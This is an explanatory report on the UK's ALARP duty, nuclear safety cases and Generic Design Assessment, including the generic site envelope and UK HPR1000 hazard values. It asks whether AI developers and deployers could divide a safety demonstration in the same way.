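# Generic and site-specific safety cases: the UK's Generic Design Assessment and whether AI developers and deployers could divide a safety demonstration in the same way

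## Safety cases, the ALARP duty and who holds it

A safety case is a document in which a company argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear power stations in Britain have to write them, and companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have more recently taken an interest in them. In both industries, the maker often does not know the context in which its system will be used. A reactor vendor hopes to sell one design for several sites, and an AI company trains one model, which other businesses put to uses the company may never see. This raises the question of whether anyone can show that such a system is safe before knowing where it will be used.

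British regulators partly allow a reactor's safety demonstration to be divided between its vendor and its operator. In Generic Design Assessment (GDA), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety and security in Great Britain, examines a design on an assumed site, before any company has committed to a real one. The company that will run the plant later answers the questions that depend on the real site or on the company itself. Together, the vendor and the operator have to prove that the plant meets the legal duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which applies far beyond the nuclear industry.

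### The duty and the test for stopping

Under section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer in Great Britain must ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the same duty to other people whom the employer's work might harm. Engineers and regulators usually say instead that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents. The duty leaves the employer to choose how to meet it, so employers and inspectors need a way to tell when the employer has done enough.

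That test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Edwards, a miner, was walking along an underground roadway when a section of it collapsed and killed him. His widow sued the Board, which argued, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's (2017) note on the case explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

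In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith described the owner as weighing the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure when the benefits exceed the costs. Under the Edwards test, it must adopt the measure even when the costs are somewhat higher than the benefits, and if it refuses, it must prove that the costs are grossly disproportionate. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

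Most real decisions fall between the two, and the case law offers little help with them. *Legislation and proportionality*, published by SHP, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal prosecution and that it predates the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have offered little guidance, but both HSE and ONR treat Edwards as the key case.

No definitive legal ruling sets how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (reissued in October 2025), quotes figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public a factor of about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher. A company may refuse a measure only if its cost exceeds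 the factor times the money value of the harm it would avert. With a factor of ten, a company could refuse a measure that would avert £1 million of harm only if it cost more than £10 million.

In an ALARP assessment, the cost of a safety measure can include lost profit, for instance from shutting a power station to install equipment. The company's ability to pay does not count, and ONR holds companies of all sizes to the same standard.

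### Good practice in place of arithmetic

ONR does not need or expect a cost-benefit analysis in most ALARP demonstrations, and it does not accept one as the whole argument. It asks what more the company could do to reduce the risk, and why the company should not do it. For most of a reactor, the company answers by following relevant good practice, meaning the standards and methods that ONR accepts as normally reducing a risk to ALARP.

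ONR's technical guidance for GDA, *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), explains that meeting an engineering standard is sufficient in many cases because the people who wrote it should already have weighed risk against cost, even if they did not put it in those terms. In many engineering disciplines, a designer therefore identifies the appropriate design code and shows that the design follows it. Codes do not usually change from site to site, which is one reason a vendor can do much of this work before a site has been chosen.

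ONR takes "good" in the phrase "relevant good practice" to mean good enough to satisfy the law, and does not normally ask for the best practice anywhere in the world. It takes "relevant" to mean suited to the circumstances. Among sources of good practice, codes that a regulator has formally approved carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' published guidance, then other written standards, and last unwritten industry custom.

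Good practice has no legal force of its own. A company may do something else if it can show that the result protects people equally well, and only a court can finally decide whether the company has met the duty. For novel designs, good practice is usually a starting point, and the company has to set out the options and justify its choice from first principles. ONR also warns vendors not to follow a standard blindly, because a measure that reduces risk in one part of a plant can add complexity or danger in another.

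ALARP still requires judgement. When the UK government drew up *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for applying ALARP in the nuclear industry, companies told it they found it hard to know when they had supplied enough evidence. Some said this had led to disproportionately cautious decisions.

### What a safety case contains

A company cannot install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a nuclear site licence, and ONR attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 2026). Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case, and ONR expects the case to demonstrate that risks are ALARP.

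ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles its inspectors use, describes the safety case as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, a company might claim that the reactor core will stay cool if the station loses its grid connection. The argument might be that several backup generators start automatically and that any one of them can drive the cooling pumps. The evidence would include records of start-up tests, calculations of the power the pumps need, and an analysis showing that no single fire or flood could disable every generator at once. The vendor can supply the tests and calculations, but nobody can complete the flood analysis without knowing how high the water might rise at the actual site.

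A safety case also has to identify the limits and conditions for safe operation. In the example, one might be the number of generators that must be working before the reactor may run. The draft principles list these limits alongside operating procedures, maintenance and inspection schedules, and staff training requirements. ONR notes that the document protects nobody unless the company puts these into effect.

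The safety case develops with the plant. Early in the design, ONR expects mainly statements of intent, claims and principles. By the time the plant operates, the case should contain full arguments and evidence. The licensee must then review it periodically and keep it up to date as equipment ages, the surroundings change and experience accumulates.

ONR intends the operator, not the regulator, to be the main reader of a safety case. In June 2026 it issued new guidance to return safety cases to what Colin Tait of ONR called their original purpose as "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk" (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

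### Two benchmarks, and why a number does not end the duty

ONR sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The boundaries come from HSE, which put the top of the tolerable band at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the bottom at 1 in a million for both. ONR has turned these boundaries into benchmarks for nuclear plants. The Basic Safety Level marks the upper limit of tolerable risk, and the Basic Safety Objective marks the point below which risk is broadly acceptable.

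Several pairs of these figures cover different groups of people and kinds of harm. For one person's risk of dying from radiation in an accident, the two levels in the 2026 draft are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 100 or more people, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

Inspectors use the benchmarks to decide where to direct their effort. The benchmarks do not define compliance, because the legal duty applies to a risk of any size. A plant whose risk falls below the lower benchmark can still be in breach if its operator has ignored a cheap and effective improvement, although ONR would not normally pursue the matter. An old plant can exceed the upper benchmark even though its operator has done everything reasonably practicable. ONR would then want a plan to reduce the risk quickly and might consider shutting the plant down. In its 2019 guidance,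 ONR tells vendors that meeting a numerical limit, whether ONR's or their own, does not justify ending the search for improvements.

In July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming the lower benchmark, the Basic Safety Objective, and changing some of its values. The new name, "Regulatory Focus Level", is meant to make clear that the benchmark guides inspectors' attention and is not a target for companies. The figure for the radiation dose that a person outside the site receives in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR expects to publish the final text in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR also intends to revisit its risk framework once a government panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk has reported.

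### Who does what, and who answers for it

In GDA, the company that submits a design is called the "requesting party" and is usually the vendor. It makes the safety case for the design, and if it finds that a further safety measure is reasonably practicable, ONR expects it to change the design without waiting for an instruction. ONR samples and challenges the case. Later, when a company applies for a licence to build on a specific site, ONR assesses the site and the applicant before deciding.

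The Environment Agency in England and Natural Resources Wales assess the environmental side of the design under separate law. Operators must use the "best available techniques" to limit the radiation that people receive from waste and discharges. This test can take in wider social, economic and environmental factors, whereas an ALARP judgement weighs only the risks and costs of the company's own business. ONR must consult the relevant environmental regulator before it grants a site licence.

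The licensee is legally responsible for safety. ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites* (2022) requires an applicant to show that it will be the primary user of the site and will have day-to-day control of nuclear activities there. It must also be an "intelligent customer", able to understand and judge the work it buys from others. A company that only filed the vendor's documents would fail this requirement. The draft principles of 2026 give the licensee prime responsibility for nuclear safety for the whole life of the installation and add that this responsibility "cannot be delegated". Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have responsibilities, but these do not relieve the licensee of its duty.

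For the same reason, success in GDA does not determine whether a plant can be built. After a successful assessment, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which states that a company could build and run the design safely and securely on a suitable site. The confirmation is neither required for a site licence nor enough to guarantee one.

When neighbouring nuclear sites have different owners, ONR expects each site to make its own ALARP justification. One site cannot refuse a safety measure on the ground that its neighbour already bears the cost of controlling the resulting risk. Two sites may present a combined justification of shared costs only if the same legal entity owns both.

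### Foundation models, developers and deployers

A foundation model is an AI model trained for general use that many different products can use. The developer trains and supplies the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation. For example, a bank might use it in a customer-service chat, and a hospital might use it to draft letters. Some companies do both, but often one organisation trains the model and another runs the product.

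Developers' interest in safety cases grew out of safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will assess and reduce the risks of all its most advanced models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, counted 16 companies that had promised to publish such frameworks and four that had done so. They argued that a company can show it has followed its framework without showing that doing so makes a particular model safe enough, and that a safety case would have to show the latter. They also valued the flexibility of safety cases, which let a developer choose whatever evidence suits a technology that changes quickly. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and researchers in government had all shown interest in safety cases.

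The evidence that safety cases work in any industry is thin, given how widely they are used. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that few empirical studies have tested this. Critics have objected that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review.

Buhl and colleagues also sketched an illustrative safety case for a current model, with the four parts they find in any safety case: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its objective is a fixed limit, a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. It does not include a duty, like the one in British law, to keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. It covers a model open to anyone with a free online account and assumes that many people will use it for purposes the developer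 has not specified. The paper's definition of a frontier AI developer excludes businesses that build products on the model.

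## What Generic Design Assessment examines and decides

### Why Britain began assessing designs before sites

In 2006 the newest nuclear power station in Britain was Sizewell B, whose public inquiry had lasted 73 months and cost £30 million. The UK government gave these figures in *The Energy Challenge*, the report of its 2006 Energy Review. Respondents to its consultation had said that new reactors would be built only if the government dealt with regulatory barriers.

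The government proposed changes to both planning and licensing. Planning inquiries would concentrate on a project's local effects, and other processes would settle the national and regulatory questions. HSE, which then regulated nuclear safety, would introduce a "pre-licensing" procedure, in which a company could win approval for a generic reactor design before spending heavily on planning and construction. The government thought a company that then built the approved design should be confident of getting a site licence without expensive late changes.

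HSE had already consulted on the idea in the spring of that year. Risktec, a consultancy, wrote in *Nuclear power* that the first phase would deal with the design, including hazards that could occur at any site, such as an earthquake or an aircraft impact, and the second with the actual site and the licence. HSE and the Environment Agency began assessing the first four designs in 2007.

When the regulators published their first joint guidance, they argued that early scrutiny would let them apply their effort while they could still influence a design, according to The Engineer's *Nuclear safety guidance published*. Changing a drawing costs a vendor far less than changing a finished pressure vessel. One assessment could also serve a whole fleet. In their *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010), HSE and the Environment Agency called this a key advantage over assessing each station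 separately as part of its licensing.

### A voluntary process with a formal entrance

GDA gives companies less certainty than the government suggested in 2006. ONR states in its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) that no GDA result has "a binding legal status". GDA is not required for a licence, but ONR expects most vendors to ask for an assessment because operators and their investors want to find serious problems before they commit their money.

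A vendor first applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which checks its finances and organisation. A minister then asks the regulators, ONR and the Environment Agency, to assess the design. The regulators consider only designs that the government has referred to them, on the ground that the choice of designs is a matter of national strategy. They alone decide whether to begin an assessment and whether to continue it.

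Two American designs have recently entered GDA. TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor, started in June (World Nuclear News, *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process*, 2026). In September the department asked the regulators to assess X-energy's Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). X-energy and its British partner Centrica already have a preferred first site at Hartlepool, but a generic assessment is still useful to them because they hope to build a fleet.

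The vendor repays all of ONR's costs from the start of the first step, including the cost of any outside contractors ONR hires. ONR warns vendors that their own costs will be much higher than its charges.

### Three steps

A full assessment takes about four years: 12 months for the first step, 12 for the second and 24 for the third. Each step is more detailed than the last, so that a vendor with a fundamentally unsuitable design learns this before paying for the most detailed work.

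In Step 1, called initiation, ONR and the vendor agree what the assessment will cover and when the vendor will supply its documents. The vendor describes the design, its main safety claims, the site conditions it has assumed and the method it will use to demonstrate ALARP. It also compares its documents with what British regulators expect, lists the gaps and proposes how to fill them.

These gaps are often largest for a design from abroad. Many countries prescribe what a reactor must have, whereas British law mostly sets goals, such as reducing risks ALARP. A safety report written for another regulator is therefore unlikely to be enough for GDA on its own, and ONR expects the ALARP demonstration to be among the biggest differences. ONR can draw on another regulator's findings, and X-energy hopes to reuse documents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed. But ONR must still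 reach its own judgement, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires of every country.

Step 2 is the fundamental assessment, in which ONR looks for "showstoppers", problems that could prevent anyone from building the design in Britain. The assessment concentrates on the claims and on the methods, codes and standards behind them. For the backup generators in the previous section, ONR might ask whether the design has enough of them and whether the vendor has a sound method for working out how they could all fail together. At this stage the vendor has to show only that the design is likely to reduce risks to ALARP.

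In Step 3, the detailed assessment, ONR examines the evidence. It might read the generator tests, check the calculations of how much power the pumps need, and commission its own calculations to compare with the vendor's. By the end it must decide whether the design is acceptable for a site within the assumed conditions.

Before each new step, the vendor reviews its own readiness and ONR decides whether to proceed. ONR requires all topics to advance together, because a conclusion in one often depends on a conclusion in another. It can postpone the next step until the vendor has supplied what is missing.

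The timetable assumes that the vendor delivers complete documents on time, and ONR regards late or incomplete documents as the largest risk to completing an assessment. Assessment also takes longer if the design keeps changing. It could go faster for a mature design that a comparable foreign regulator has already assessed, but ONR does not think the time for a full assessment could fall by more than half.

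### Twenty-two topics and a sample

ONR typically examines 22 technical topics for a complete design. Many are branches of engineering, such as civil, mechanical and electrical engineering, and control and instrumentation. Others concern faults, severe accidents, and hazards such as fire or flooding that start inside or outside the plant. The list also covers the people who will run the plant, how the vendor manages its work, radioactive waste, and decommissioning.

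Security is one of the 22, but ONR does not apply the ALARP test to it. ONR reasons that the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" who plans deliberately, so nobody can estimate the risk numerically as engineers do for many safety risks. Instead, the government specifies the threat, and the vendor shows that its design can meet the required standard of protection. Anyone who tried to apply ALARP to the deliberate misuse of an AI model would face the same difficulty.

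ONR reviews the main claims and arguments broadly and then samples the evidence, mostly where a weakness would be most serious. It also takes some samples from less significant areas and from those where the vendor seems to have the least control over the risk. ONR tells the vendor in advance which parts it plans to sample, but warns the vendor not to limit its work to those parts.

ONR leaves much of the case unread, so it also has to judge how the vendor produced it. In Step 1 it examines whether the authors were suitably qualified, whether someone independent reviewed their work and whether the vendor has a formal procedure for approving it. The less likely the vendor claims a system is to fail, the more rigorous ONR expects the process behind that claim to be. A fault in the sampled pages may reveal a weakness in the whole case, but ONR could still miss a fault confined to pages it did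 not read.

ONR raises matters with the vendor in three ways. It uses a Regulatory Query to request clarification. This does not imply that anything is wrong. It issues a Regulatory Observation when it finds a possible shortfall that the vendor must work to resolve, and a Regulatory Issue when it finds a shortfall serious enough to prevent it from accepting the design. ONR publishes the observations and issues, along with the vendor's plans for resolving them. The vendor must also put its safety case on a public website, without the commercially confidential and security-sensitive parts, and respond to comments.

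### What ONR can conclude

At the end of a full assessment, ONR can issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC), issue an interim DAC, or refuse. A DAC covers only sites within the generic site envelope, the range of site conditions the vendor has assumed. After a public consultation, the Environment Agency makes a parallel decision about waste and discharges and can issue a Statement of Design Acceptability.

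An interim DAC means that ONR is largely satisfied but has found one or more GDA issues, which are significant problems that it believes the vendor can solve. In 2010, HSE and the Environment Agency gave as one example a safety case that had yet to show that the buildings could withstand high winds and earthquakes. ONR issues an interim DAC only if the vendor has a credible plan and timetable for resolving each issue. Nobody may begin nuclear safety-related construction until the issues are closed.

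ONR distinguishes these from assessment findings, which it passes to the future licensee because they depend on things like the site, the operator's choices or tests on finished equipment. It can issue a full DAC with many assessment findings attached. If ONR finds a significant and unacceptable shortfall, it issues no DAC and publishes its conclusions. The vendor may then do more work and try again.

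ONR publishes a GDA statement at each stage, and a vendor may stop after Step 2 with only that statement and no DAC. The statement records how far ONR's assessment has gone, how confident ONR is and what it would still need to see. In its Step 2 statement on the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, quoted in NS Energy's *UK SMR Competition*, ONR reported that it had found no significant issues that might prevent a DAC. Holtec's SMR-300 completed Step 2 with no "fundamental shortfalls" but with 14 areas that needed more work, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Advanced Reactor Hits Key Milestone in Former Coal Plant Transformation*.

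Stopping after Step 2 postpones the detailed work. If a company later wants to build the design, ONR carries out the equivalent of Step 3 for the specific site, and the licensee has to resolve whatever Step 2 left open.

### What a DAC settles

The main benefit of a DAC is that ONR undertakes not to reassess the parts of the safety case it has already assessed when a licensee asks for permission to build. In 2010 the regulators expected the licensee to carry the generic documents into its own safety case "largely unchanged" and to add site details.

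This undertaking holds only while its basis remains valid. If the vendor or licensee changes the design, ONR may reassess whatever the change affects, including other parts of the plant. ONR would also reconsider a DAC if new information, such as a revised engineering standard, undermined its original judgement.

A DAC is valid for ten years, the same interval at which British licensees must review the safety of their existing plants. To renew it, the vendor must review the generic case as a licensee would review an operating plant. ONR expects this to take less work than the original assessment, but it may require improvements that have become reasonably practicable since, even if the design met the ALARP test when ONR accepted it.

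The operator still needs a site licence and, once licensed, ONR's specific permission before it begins any construction that matters to nuclear safety.

A DAC describes a design only as "capable of" being built and operated safely, because much of the evidence does not exist until a manufacturer, usually chosen by the operator, has completed the detailed design of the equipment or tested the finished parts. For the generators, the vendor might specify how quickly they must start and how reliable they must be, and the licensee would later show that the machines it bought meet the specification. HSE and the Environment Agency said in 2010 that they had designed GDA to assess the generic safety case and "not the adequacy of the actual final design".

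### Freezing the design

A reactor design keeps changing while ONR assesses it, because the vendor's engineers refine it and ONR's questions lead to further changes. If the vendor replaced a cooling pump with a more powerful one, the backup generators might no longer supply enough electricity, and the calculation showing that they could would be out of date.

ONR deals with this by making the vendor fix the design under assessment. The vendor submits a design reference, which lists every document that defines the design, and freezes it on an agreed date, the Design Reference Point. ONR and the vendor agree the first such date during Step 2. ONR requires the generic safety case to "align exactly" with the plant in the design reference.

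The vendor can still make changes after the freeze, but only through a control procedure that ONR has agreed. ONR expects this procedure to resemble the one licensees use to modify a plant under construction. The vendor sorts each proposed change by its possible effect on safety and security, with a committee overseeing the sorting, and alerts ONR to the more significant changes. ONR wants changes kept to a minimum unless safety or security requires them. It can exclude a late change from the assessment, since a large one might leave it too little time to judge the result. When ONR accepts a change, the vendor updates the design reference and agrees a new date.

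The safety documents need similar control, because a vendor submits many of them over several years and withdraws or revises some along the way. The vendor keeps a master document submission list, which shows the current version of everything it has submitted. ONR accepts no new information for a step after that step's cut-off date.

Near the end of the assessment, the vendor consolidates the safety case, the design reference and the master list into one consistent set. The DAC refers to that set by name, so a future licensee can see exactly which design ONR accepted and on what evidence.

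The freeze works less well if the vendor takes a long break. ONR warns that when a vendor waits before resolving the issues in an interim DAC, its engineers will probably have changed the design and standards may have changed too. Both can add to the remaining work.

### When an assessment would not be meaningful

ONR will only carry out a "meaningful" assessment, in which the vendor supplies enough information on all the relevant topics and ONR examines a sample of it thoroughly against its standards, including ALARP. ONR applies this condition when it agrees the scope in Step 1 and throughout the process. It also wants the design to be mature enough that ONR does not end up helping the vendor to design the reactor.

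A vendor may leave out a topic it lacks information on if someone can deal with it properly later. ONR illustrates this rule with six kinds of proposal. The Environment Agency stops its assessment if a vendor excludes a critical topic or too many topics.

| What the vendor offers | How far ONR would go | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| A full plant design | Steps 1 to 3 | DAC |
| One complete module of a plant with several, in full detail but without the interactions between modules | Steps 1 to 3 | GDA statement |
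| Major parts of a plant, at an early stage of design | Steps 1 and 2 | GDA statement |
| A concept for a whole plant | Steps 1 and 2 | GDA statement |
| Part of a plant that relies on supporting systems the vendor has left out | No assessment | None |
| One distinctive safety system, such as the control and instrumentation | No assessment | None |

ONR refuses the partial plant because the vendor has omitted systems that ONR would need to examine to reach a reasoned judgement. It refuses the single safety system because, without the plant around it, ONR lacks the analysis and context for a balanced assessment. ONR adds that it is not in a position to qualify individual systems or components "which may be used in a range of applications".

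The missing context would matter, for example, in assessing a control system that shuts the reactor down when the core becomes too hot. How quickly the system must act depends on how fast the core heats up, and how reliable it must be depends on what other protection the plant has. A vendor could prove that the system responds within two seconds, but ONR could not tell whether that was fast enough. It also could not tell whether a faster system was reasonably practicable, because the benefit of the extra speed depends on the rest of the plant. When ONR applies its principles to a safety case, it gives priority to the overall balance of safety and does not make a separate ALARP judgement against each principle.

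ONR does not refuse to assess a design just because it is incomplete. It would assess a single reactor module in full, because a module contains enough of the plant for ONR to examine its safety in isolation. If the vendor had not analysed how modules might affect one another, ONR would withhold a DAC. The vendor would still get a judgement on the module, and a later assessment would cover the interactions.

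GDA therefore separates a plant from its site, which is much easier than separating a component from its plant. A foundation model could resemble either a plant or a component, depending on its use. If a model gives a stranger instructions for making a weapon, the danger depends mostly on the model and its safeguards, which the developer could present as something close to a complete design. If a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' records, the danger depends on which records it receives, who checks the summaries and what doctors do with them. For that use, the developer would be in much the same position as a vendor offering a control system for a plant that ONR had never seen.

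Both refusals concern the purpose of GDA, and ONR justifies them partly by the limits on its staff. They do not rule out assessing a component separately under another scheme, in which the assessor states what the component can do and the builder of the whole system shows that this is enough.

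## The generic site envelope

The design reference defines the plant that ONR assesses, and the generic site envelope defines the range of site conditions in which the vendor claims the plant would be safe. ONR lets the vendor choose how broad this range is, provided the vendor states clearly which site characteristics it has included and excluded. A broader range covers more sites but makes heavier demands on the design.

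Vendors have usually started from the eight places that the government listed in 2011 as potentially suitable for new nuclear power stations, all on or beside existing nuclear sites. GE Vernova's *BWRX-300 Preliminary Safety Report*, which covers a small boiling water reactor, uses the most severe value across all eight for each hazard that the company could treat generically.

### What the envelope contains

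The vendor has to specify the plant's heat sink, meaning the water or air that carries away its unused heat. This choice can restrict where a company may build the design. For the UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor, Hitachi-GE assumed a coastal site with "once-through" cooling, in which the plant draws in seawater, uses it once and returns it. In *Generic design assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor* (2017), the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales warned that any acceptance would apply only to sites of that kind. The agencies would have to reassess any other cooling method when an operator applied for environmental permits.

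The vendor also states the type and reliability of the grid connection it assumes. A nuclear plant needs outside power to cool its core when its own turbine has stopped, so a poor connection would make it rely on its backup generators more often.

The vendor makes assumptions about how many people live near the site, how they are spread around it and what emergency arrangements protect them. These assumptions have to fit the government's policy on where nuclear stations may be built.

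External hazards make up the largest part of the envelope. These are events that begin outside the site and that the operator has little control over, such as earthquakes, floods, extreme weather and aircraft crashes. The vendor must allow for foreseeable changes during the plant's life, including climate change, but need not quantify every hazard. ONR accepts that only the licensee can analyse some hazards in detail, because they depend so heavily on the site, and that for others the vendor can offer some reassurance but no final answer.

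Finally, the vendor needs a distance from the reactor to the boundary fence and a description of the weather, because both affect how much of a radioactive release reaches people outside. Hitachi-GE assumed a flat coastal plain with no rivers, no protected wildlife sites nearby and no aquifer used for water supply. It also assumed that a family living close to the site would receive the highest dose from releases to the air, and a fisherman's family the highest dose from discharges to the sea.

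These doses were not always based on worst-case assumptions. Hitachi-GE used pessimistic weather in its early calculations and weather more typical of the coast in its most detailed one. For the rate at which local seawater mixes with the wider sea, it used data from Wylfa in north Wales, and the environmental regulators asked it to justify the choice. The regulators concluded that the site was realistic, "although not the most conservative site". They accepted this because the earlier calculations covered worse conditions, and the Environment Agency also ran its own calculation with a less favourable site. For the UK HPR1000, a more recent design, the Environment Agency's *Generic site doses to public and dose rates to wildlife* records a judgement that the assumptions were "quite cautious" and would tend to cover the worst case for discharges to the sea.

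### The UK HPR1000's numbers

General Nuclear System Ltd (GNSL) submitted the UK HPR1000, the British version of a Chinese pressurised water reactor, to GDA. GNSL's *Pre-Construction Safety Report Chapter 3 Generic Site Characteristics* (2021) describes an envelope drawn from three of the government's eight sites. Bradwell in Essex was the intended location. GNSL added Sizewell, which is fairly close to Bradwell and has similar conditions, and Hinkley Point for comparison.

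GNSL began with a long list of hazards from international guidance and earlier assessments. It dismissed a few, including meteorites and volcanoes, and left many others to the licensing of a real site, among them tsunamis, storm surges, coastal erosion, ship collisions and jellyfish, which can block a plant's cooling-water intakes. It then set values for the rest. ONR expects a cautious estimate of the level that conditions would exceed only once in 10,000 years for a natural hazard, or once in 100,000 years for a man-made one.

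GNSL compared each envelope value with the one used for the reference plant, Fangchenggang unit 3 in southern China, and normally adopted the more severe of the two as the design value.

| Hazard | Before climate change | Climate allowance | Envelope value | Design value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, peak horizontal ground acceleration | 0.3 g | None | 0.3 g | 0.3 g |
| Highest air temperature | 41.5 °C | 7 °C | 48.5 °C | 48.5 °C |
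| Strongest three-second gust | 41.66 m/s | 2 m/s | 43.66 m/s | 80 m/s |
| Rain in one hour | 163 mm | 53 mm | 216 mm | 216 mm |
| Rain in 24 hours | 228 mm | 74 mm | 302 mm | 302 mm |
| Highest seawater temperature | 28 °C | 5.5 °C | 33.5 °C | 33.5 °C |
| Height of flood water | Left to site licensing | – | – | – |

The earthquake figure of 0.3 g is the greatest horizontal acceleration of the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. GNSL combined it with standard patterns of shaking from the European Utility Requirements, a common specification for new reactors. In its *Step 4 Assessment of External Hazards for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), ONR compared 0.3 g with earlier studies of British sites. The highest value in those studies was 0.261 g, at Bradwell, so the envelope exceeds it by about 15%.

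The climate allowance caused more argument. GNSL first offered a choice of methods, one of which assumed fairly low greenhouse gas emissions. ONR thought that assumption "quite optimistic" and less cautious than the approach it had accepted in the past. GNSL then chose a higher-emissions scenario and a value towards the severe end of the projections. It made no allowance for warming in the minimum air temperature, −22 °C, because extreme cold should become rarer. GNSL could not identify a clear effect of climate change on wind, so it added 2 m/s based on judgement.

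The envelope's highest air temperature was higher than the value used for the Chinese plant. ONR therefore asked GNSL to show that the ventilation and air conditioning could cope, and was eventually satisfied. The design wind speed of 80 m/s, however, is far above any in the envelope.

Hinkley Point has the heaviest extreme rain of the three sites, and Bradwell has the largest projected increase. For the rainfall figures, GNSL applied Bradwell's percentage increase to Hinkley Point's rain, which gives an imaginary site with heavier extreme rain than any of the real ones.

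GNSL could not give a flood height, because it depends on the shape of the coast and the level at which the licensee builds. Vendors have sometimes proposed leaving out flooding by assuming a "dry site", where the ground is above the worst expected flood. ONR objects that some of the proposed British sites would not be dry, and that a flood could still be worse than expected. It expects every vendor to show how the plant would cope with water around the buildings, whatever the source.

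A licensee therefore has to compare the value measured at its site with the values in the envelope and the design. Gusts of 60 m/s would exceed the UK HPR1000 envelope value but fall well below the design value. Rainfall of 350 mm in a day would exceed both, so the licensee would have to do more analysis and perhaps change the design.

Hinkley Point, one of GNSL's own sites, fell outside the company's generic site envelope. Engineers describe ground partly by the speed at which shaking travels through it, which is low in soft clay and high in hard rock. GNSL set the envelope using data from Heathrow Terminal 5, which stands on the same London Clay as Bradwell. The envelope's upper limit was 350 m/s, but the rock at Hinkley Point reaches about 1,100 m/s. ONR called this a minor shortfall because the design itself covered ground from 150 to 1,100 m/s.

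### Why one bad site can stand for many

An envelope saves work because a vendor can analyse one imaginary site instead of every real one. Suppose that a site has *n* characteristics, x₁ to xₙ, such as its strongest gust and its heaviest rain, and that the envelope sets an upper limit for each, u₁ to uₙ. Let H be the harm the plant might cause under given conditions. If H never falls when any characteristic increases, then for every site inside the envelope:

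H(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ H(u₁, …, uₙ)

If the harm is acceptable when every characteristic is at its limit, it is acceptable at every site within the limits, so assessors do not need to know which site the operator will choose.

This depends on harm only rising, or only falling, as a site value increases. Air temperature does not meet that condition, because both extreme heat and extreme cold can damage equipment, but the vendor can set a limit at each end. Ground stiffness is more difficult because a building shakes most when the ground moves at the building's natural frequency, and the ground that produces this effect may be neither the softest nor the hardest in the range. Engineers therefore check several types of ground. The UK HPR1000 design uses three, at 150, 500 and 1,100 m/s, and the engineers have to judge whether anything worse could lie between them.

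The inequality also assumes that the vendor has analysed all the limits together. Vendors do not do this, because an earthquake and a gust that are each expected once in 10,000 years would almost never coincide. For two unrelated hazards, GNSL combined one at its design value with the other at a level expected about once in 100 years. Where hazards share a cause, it considered both at their design values. Where one hazard triggers another, such as an earthquake starting a fire, it analysed the consequences of the second hazard.

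A plant that can withstand each hazard separately may still fail when hazards occur together. ONR gives the example of wind damaging the lightning protection just before a strike. Fukushima Dai-ichi survived the 2011 earthquake but lost its grid connection, then the flood that followed disabled the emergency power and three reactors melted down. Partway through the UK HPR1000 assessment, ONR found that GNSL had left out some credible combinations of hazards, and GNSL had to add them.

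The envelope also protects only against the characteristics it includes. If it left out storm surge, a design could pass every test in the table and still be unsafe on a coast with severe surges. Engineers have long lists of natural hazards to work from, but nobody has a comparable list of what people might do with an AI model.

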